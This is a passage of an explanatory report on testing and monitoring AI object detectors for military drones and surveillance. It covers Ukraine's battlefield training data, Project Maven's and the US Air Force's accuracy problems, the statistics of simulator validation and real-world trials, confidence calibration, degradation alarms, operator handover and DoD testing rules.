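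That reply describes how Ukraine uses its own detection system today, and may not cover every model that companies train on the footage. The ministry's August announcement also lists drones that enter an area, detect a target autonomously and act according to "mission logic". It doesn't mention confirmation by an operator. According to Fakti.bg, The New York Times reported that most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target, but that Russia and Ukraine have both used a few fully autonomous ones. How the Geneva Conventions apply to such weapons remains unsettled.

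Consent is a separate problem that the ministry's announcements do not address. Soldiers under attack cannot agree to become training data, and those who are killed cannot object later. The ministry anonymises the data and delays their release, but according to Livingstone this is meant to protect personnel who are still fighting, and it does little for the people shown under attack. A state defending itself could argue that armies have long studied recordings of combat and that it cannot ask its enemy for permission. This defence is weaker for a commercial archive with undisclosed sources, because outsiders cannot tell whether even the crews who filmed the footage agreed to its sale. Developers who only need to detect vehicles could avoid part of the problem by leaving out footage of people.

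### Control over access

The main argument for restricting access is security. Walrus warned that training images can reveal areas of operation, tactics and targeting. Steckler and Winter-Levy add the political argument that a country loses its bargaining power when it hands over its data, whereas Ukraine can update or withdraw permissions, and partners who leave lose the supply of new footage.

They also acknowledge that battlefield data lose value as wars change, that synthetic data are improving rapidly, and that partners may invest in alternatives if Ukraine restricts access too much. They still expect Ukraine's advantage to last because they doubt that exercises or simulation can reproduce a live battlefield on this scale, but they cite no detector tests to support this.

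Restricted access also makes it harder for developers to spot wrong labels, printed crosshairs or a bias towards the centre of the frame, because they cannot look through the images freely. Independent researchers cannot check the ministry's 70 percent figure without the footage and its labels. The ministry could keep the videos private and still allow such checks by letting outside researchers submit detectors trained on synthetic data and publishing their scores beside those of its own models.

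## Testing before deployment and monitoring in use

Testing before deployment estimates how often a detector will fail in given conditions, and monitoring in use checks whether it still works in those conditions. Both need real images, because simulated ones cannot reveal effects the simulator leaves out. Two American programs show what can happen when a model is given images unlike those it was trained on.

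### The Air Force test and Project Maven

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Simpson said that when it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account does not show which change reduced accuracy the most.

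Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone video and, later, satellite images. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, repeats accuracy figures from Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. York does not give the number of images or say whether the soldiers' 84 percent included snowy scenes.

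As reported, the problem in both cases was a shift from one kind of real image to another, although neither account describes the full training set. Neither case is a documented failure of synthetic data. The Defense One article mentions synthetic images only as something researchers increasingly use when real ones are scarce, and does not say that the Air Force program trained on them. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said its models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The team collected more satellite images, including some of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and retrained the models on them, after which they began to find targets.

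Maven's use has grown faster than the public evidence about its accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the part run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had 20,000 active users by May 2025. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the drones she investigated. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt the tracking of a vessel.

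### What a simulated test can miss

Suppose that the same simulator supplies both the training and the test images, and that it cannot produce lens flare. Each real frame shows one vehicle, and 10 percent of the frames contain flare. The detector misses 4 percent of vehicles in frames without flare and 60 percent in frames with it. Its true miss rate is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 60% = 9.6%

At best, the simulated test measures the 4 percent. Testing on a million independent frames shrinks the statistical margin of error to about 0.04 percentage points, but the result is still less than half the true rate. A simulator from another company helps only if it includes the missing effect, so neither simulator can reveal the problem if both use an ideal pinhole camera.

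Simulated tests are better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this use of synthetic data a "probe" because it lets researchers change one condition at a time. A tester can render the same truck in the same place, raise the sensor noise in steps, and note the level at which the detector starts to miss the truck. Field footage rarely isolates one condition, because conditions such as darkness and blur tend to occur together. If the detector fails in the simulator, testers know what to look for with the real camera.

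### Validating a simulator with matched scenes

To find out how far a simulator can be trusted for testing, developers can compare it with real recordings of the same scenes:

1. Place vehicles at measured positions and film them with the camera that the detector will use. Record the weather, the camera settings and, for thermal cameras, the surface temperatures.
2. Rebuild each scene in the simulator from these measurements.
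3. Run the same detector, with the same confidence threshold, on the real and simulated images.
4. Compare the results separately for each condition.

An overall average can hide large errors that cancel out. In this invented example, the simulator makes glare too easy and rain too hard:

| Condition (equal numbers of scenes) | Detected in real images | Detected in simulated images |
|---|---|---|
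| Clear | 94% | 90% |
| Glare | 60% | 84% |
| Rain | 86% | 66% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

Developers can also compare contrast, noise and box position in each pair to help find which stage of the imaging chain causes the difference.

The pairs can then correct a larger simulated test. As an illustration, suppose that a detector finds the vehicle in 92 percent of 10,000 simulated frames. In 200 matched pairs, it finds 78 percent of the vehicles in the real images and 90 percent in the simulated ones. The simulator is therefore 12 percentage points too optimistic on the pairs, and the corrected estimate is

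92% + (78% − 90%) = 80%

The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the two images in a pair give different results. The 200 pairs might divide as follows:

| | Detected in simulated image | Missed in simulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in real image | 150 | 6 |
| Missed in real image | 30 | 14 |

The results differ in 36 pairs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 74 to 86 percent. The 200 real images alone would give an estimate of 78 percent with almost the same margin, so the 10,000 simulated frames add little precision here, but they do adjust for the choice of scenes. The detector scored two points lower on the simulated images in the pairs than on the full simulated set, so the paired scenes may have been slightly harder than average. The interval would be narrower if the simulated and real results matched more often.

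The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The 200 pairs are a random sample of the scenes in the large test, or at least represent them well.
- The large test contains conditions in the same proportions as the intended use.
- The pairs are independent of one another, and the labels on the real images are correct.
- Nobody used the pairs to tune the detector or the simulator.

The first assumption is the easiest to violate. If testers filmed all 200 scenes on dry days, they have no evidence that the 12-point correction holds in rain, however many rainy frames the simulator produces. They need separate pairs and a separate correction for each condition that matters.

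### How many real trials a claim needs

Even a perfect test score leaves some uncertainty. If a detector fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 trials without a failure. If the detector fails once, they need about 475 trials in total to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 630.

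These numbers apply to each condition separately. Four kinds of weather, three distances, and day and night make 24 combinations, which would take 7,200 successful trials at 300 each. TNO's test of 15 vehicle types used 449 photographs, or about 30 per type. Even if a detector had recognised one type in all 30, its miss rate for that type could still have been almost 10 percent.

Frames from the same video are not independent trials. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but if they show one truck from one direction, they are close to a single trial. For clips of equal length, a common approximation is

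effective number of trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of frames per clip and r is the correlation between results within a clip. Ten clips of 30 frames with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 19 independent trials. A perfect score on all 300 frames would then show only that the failure rate is below about 15 percent.

Most of the detectors in the experiments described so far miss far more than 1 percent of objects, so a perfect score is unrealistic. It makes more sense to measure the detection rate and report the margin of error. Estimating a rate of about 80 percent to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 independent trials. Measuring false alarms requires separate trials in scenes without vehicles.

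### Operating limits and calibrated confidence

Test results apply only to the conditions that the tests covered. Developers can state these conditions as operating limits, such as a minimum vehicle size in pixels, a maximum amount of blur or a minimum contrast-to-noise ratio. Limits are most useful if the system can check them during use. A blur limit is easier to check than "good visibility", which is open to interpretation, because software can calculate blur from the camera's rotation speed and exposure time. The camera in the earlier motion example has 10.7 pixels per degree. With a 10-millisecond exposure and a limit of 3 pixels of blur, the system would be outside its limits whenever the camera turned faster than about 28 degrees per second.

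The detector's own confidence can serve as a warning only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 percent of detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. In the Air Force test, confidence and accuracy differed by about 65 percentage points.

A detector can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in each condition. Suppose a detector gives every detection a confidence of 0.9. Nine tenths of its detections are made in clear weather, where it is right 95% of the time, and the rest are made in glare, where it is right 45% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so it appears perfectly calibrated, but an operator working in glare should not trust its confidence score.

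A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no score, it divides the value z in the confidence formula by a number T, which developers choose using labelled images:

new confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75. A confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however large T is, so this method could not lower a score of 0.9 to match the 25 percent accuracy in the Air Force test. Adding an offset to z could, but choosing the offset requires labelled images from the new sensor. Neither correction changes the order of detections by confidence, so neither improves the separation of correct detections from wrong ones.

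Correcting confidence scores does not help with missed vehicles, because the detector draws no box around them and so gives them no score. If fog hides everything, the detector's output looks the same as it would over an empty field.

### Alarms for degraded images

An out-of-distribution alarm looks at the input rather than the detections. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, developed one specifically for image damage. The researchers, from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, added a small network that reads features from several layers of a detector's backbone and condenses them into a short list of numbers, z. The method works as follows:

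1. Damage clean images with random sequences of blur, noise, compression and similar effects.
2. Train the small network to give similar values of z to different pictures with the same damage, and different values to pictures with different damage. This makes z depend on the damage more than on what the picture shows.
3. Average z over clean images to obtain a reference, μ.
4. In use, calculate the score 1 − z·μ for each frame. The score is zero if z and μ point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
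5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which developers set using clean images so that only a chosen share of them cause false alarms.

The alarm runs alongside the detector and does not change its output. Becker and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs with artificial damage at five levels of severity. The damage was not identical to the kind used in training. They measured performance by AUROC, the percentage chance that the alarm scores a randomly chosen damaged image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring would give 50.

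| Warning signal | Mildest damage | Medium | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, with YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Features from an image-quality model (ARNIQA) | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| General out-of-distribution method (activation histograms) | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Detection confidence (RetinaNet) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |

Confidence was barely better than chance at detecting mild damage. The new method also worked without retraining on five other collections of artificially damaged images. On the two that contain drone images, VisDrone and UAVDT, its scores ranged from 84 to 99 depending on the severity of the damage.

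On real driving images in snow, fog and heavy rain, the scores ranged from about 64 to 97. Becker and colleagues found that adding artificial weather to the training images improved the results. The range shows that the alarm is also subject to the sim-to-real gap, because it is trained on simulated damage but has to detect real damage.

AUROC does not show how many damaged frames an alarm would catch at a useful threshold. As a rough illustration, assume that the scores of clean and damaged images follow bell curves of equal width, and allow false alarms on 1 percent of clean frames:

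| AUROC | Share of damaged frames that trigger the alarm |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4% |
| 89 | 27% |
| 97 | 64% |

At 30 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means about 18 false alarms a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove isolated ones, but neighbouring frames are so similar that false alarms may come in runs. Becker and colleagues score each frame separately and leave video sequences to future work.

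The alarm also measures image damage rather than detection errors. In the winter tests by Krišto and colleagues, an alarm that responded to rain would have interrupted a thermal detector that was working well. A sharp image that shows a new vehicle type or was taken from an unfamiliar angle might not trigger the alarm, because step 2 trains the network to ignore content. General out-of-distribution methods respond more to new content, but they can flag a harmless new landscape. A system could use both kinds of alarm, but this would cause more interruptions.

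For a detector trained on synthetic data, developers would do better to calculate μ from good real images, which need no labels, taken with the target camera. If they use clean renders instead, ordinary noise in a real camera could push every frame over the threshold. Becker and colleagues note that a change of camera may require a new threshold.

### Handing over to a person

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a sensible response. The system might take another picture, switch to a different model, mark its detections as unreliable, or pass the decision to a person. That person may not decide any better, since they may see the same damaged picture. Operators therefore need something the detector lacks, such as recent clear frames, a second sensor or extra time.

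The warning also has to come early enough for a person to respond. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it came too late or not at all. On a drone, jamming may cut the link to the operator at the same time as it disrupts navigation, so developers have to decide in advance what the system does if the operator doesn't respond. The cautious choice is to stop relying on its detections.

People can also approve a detector's output without really checking it. Kraus recounts that an officer in Manson's book described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." By contrast, Hendrix records Manson's account that analysts in Somalia found the flickering boxes of early Maven models distracting and soon stopped using the software. The boxes flickered because those models processed each video frame separately. In both cases, people's reliance on the system had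 little to do with whether a particular detection was right.

Testers can measure this by adding known errors to an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. By the same arithmetic as for detectors, if operators reject all of 60 independent planted errors, testers can be 95 percent confident that operators accept fewer than about 5 percent of errors of that kind at that workload. Results from a relaxed operator watching one video feed are little help in predicting how a tired operator will perform with ten.

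### Official testing rules

The United States has the most detailed official rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It accompanies the general rules on operational testing in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual focuses on supervised learning, which is how most object detectors are trained, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning.

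The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to adjust its settings, and they share a third set with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, has no images in common with the others. It must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must withhold it from the developers, because developers often choose the best version of a detector on the same images they use to report its accuracy.

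The independent test set may contain real data, synthetic data or both. Test plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic, and testers must check how faithfully their simulations represent the system and its environment. But the manual sets no minimum number of real trials. A test set made by the same simulator as the training data could satisfy the rule on separate images and still lack everything the simulator leaves out. Testers would have to judge whether such a set was operationally representative.

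The manual requires program managers to define criteria for retesting a system in service, and test plans must include monitoring for changes in the design or the environment. Testers must also support timely detection of data drift (a gradual change in the incoming data) and the ability to return to an earlier version of the model. The manual notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models, and that compressing a model for another device can change its behaviour. A compressed model on a drone therefore needs its own tests, even if the larger original passed.

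Two 2025 guidebooks from the US Department of Defense offer further advice but have less authority than the manual. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, on developmental testing, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test. Calibrated trust means that people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators.

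NGA announced a pilot of its own accreditation scheme for computer vision models in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). NGA says accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a program's development and testing procedures. Accreditation therefore means that NGA considers those procedures sound, but it does not establish how accurate a model is in snow or glare.

The British and NATO documents are more general. The UK defence ministry's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers assurance throughout a system's life. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use call for testing systems within well-defined uses throughout their life cycle, and leave certification to NATO or national procedures.

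Retesting is the hardest step to fit into the pace of a war. Maven's team retrained its models overnight, which leaves no time to collect 300 new trials for every condition. A practical compromise is to run the old and new versions on a stored set of real images and examine the cases where their results differ. Suppose the set has 2,000 images with one vehicle each. The new version finds 60 vehicles that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one found, so recall rises by 2 points. But if the set includes 100 night images, and these account for 3 of the gains and 15 of the losses, recall at night has fallen by 12 points and the old version should stay in use after dark.
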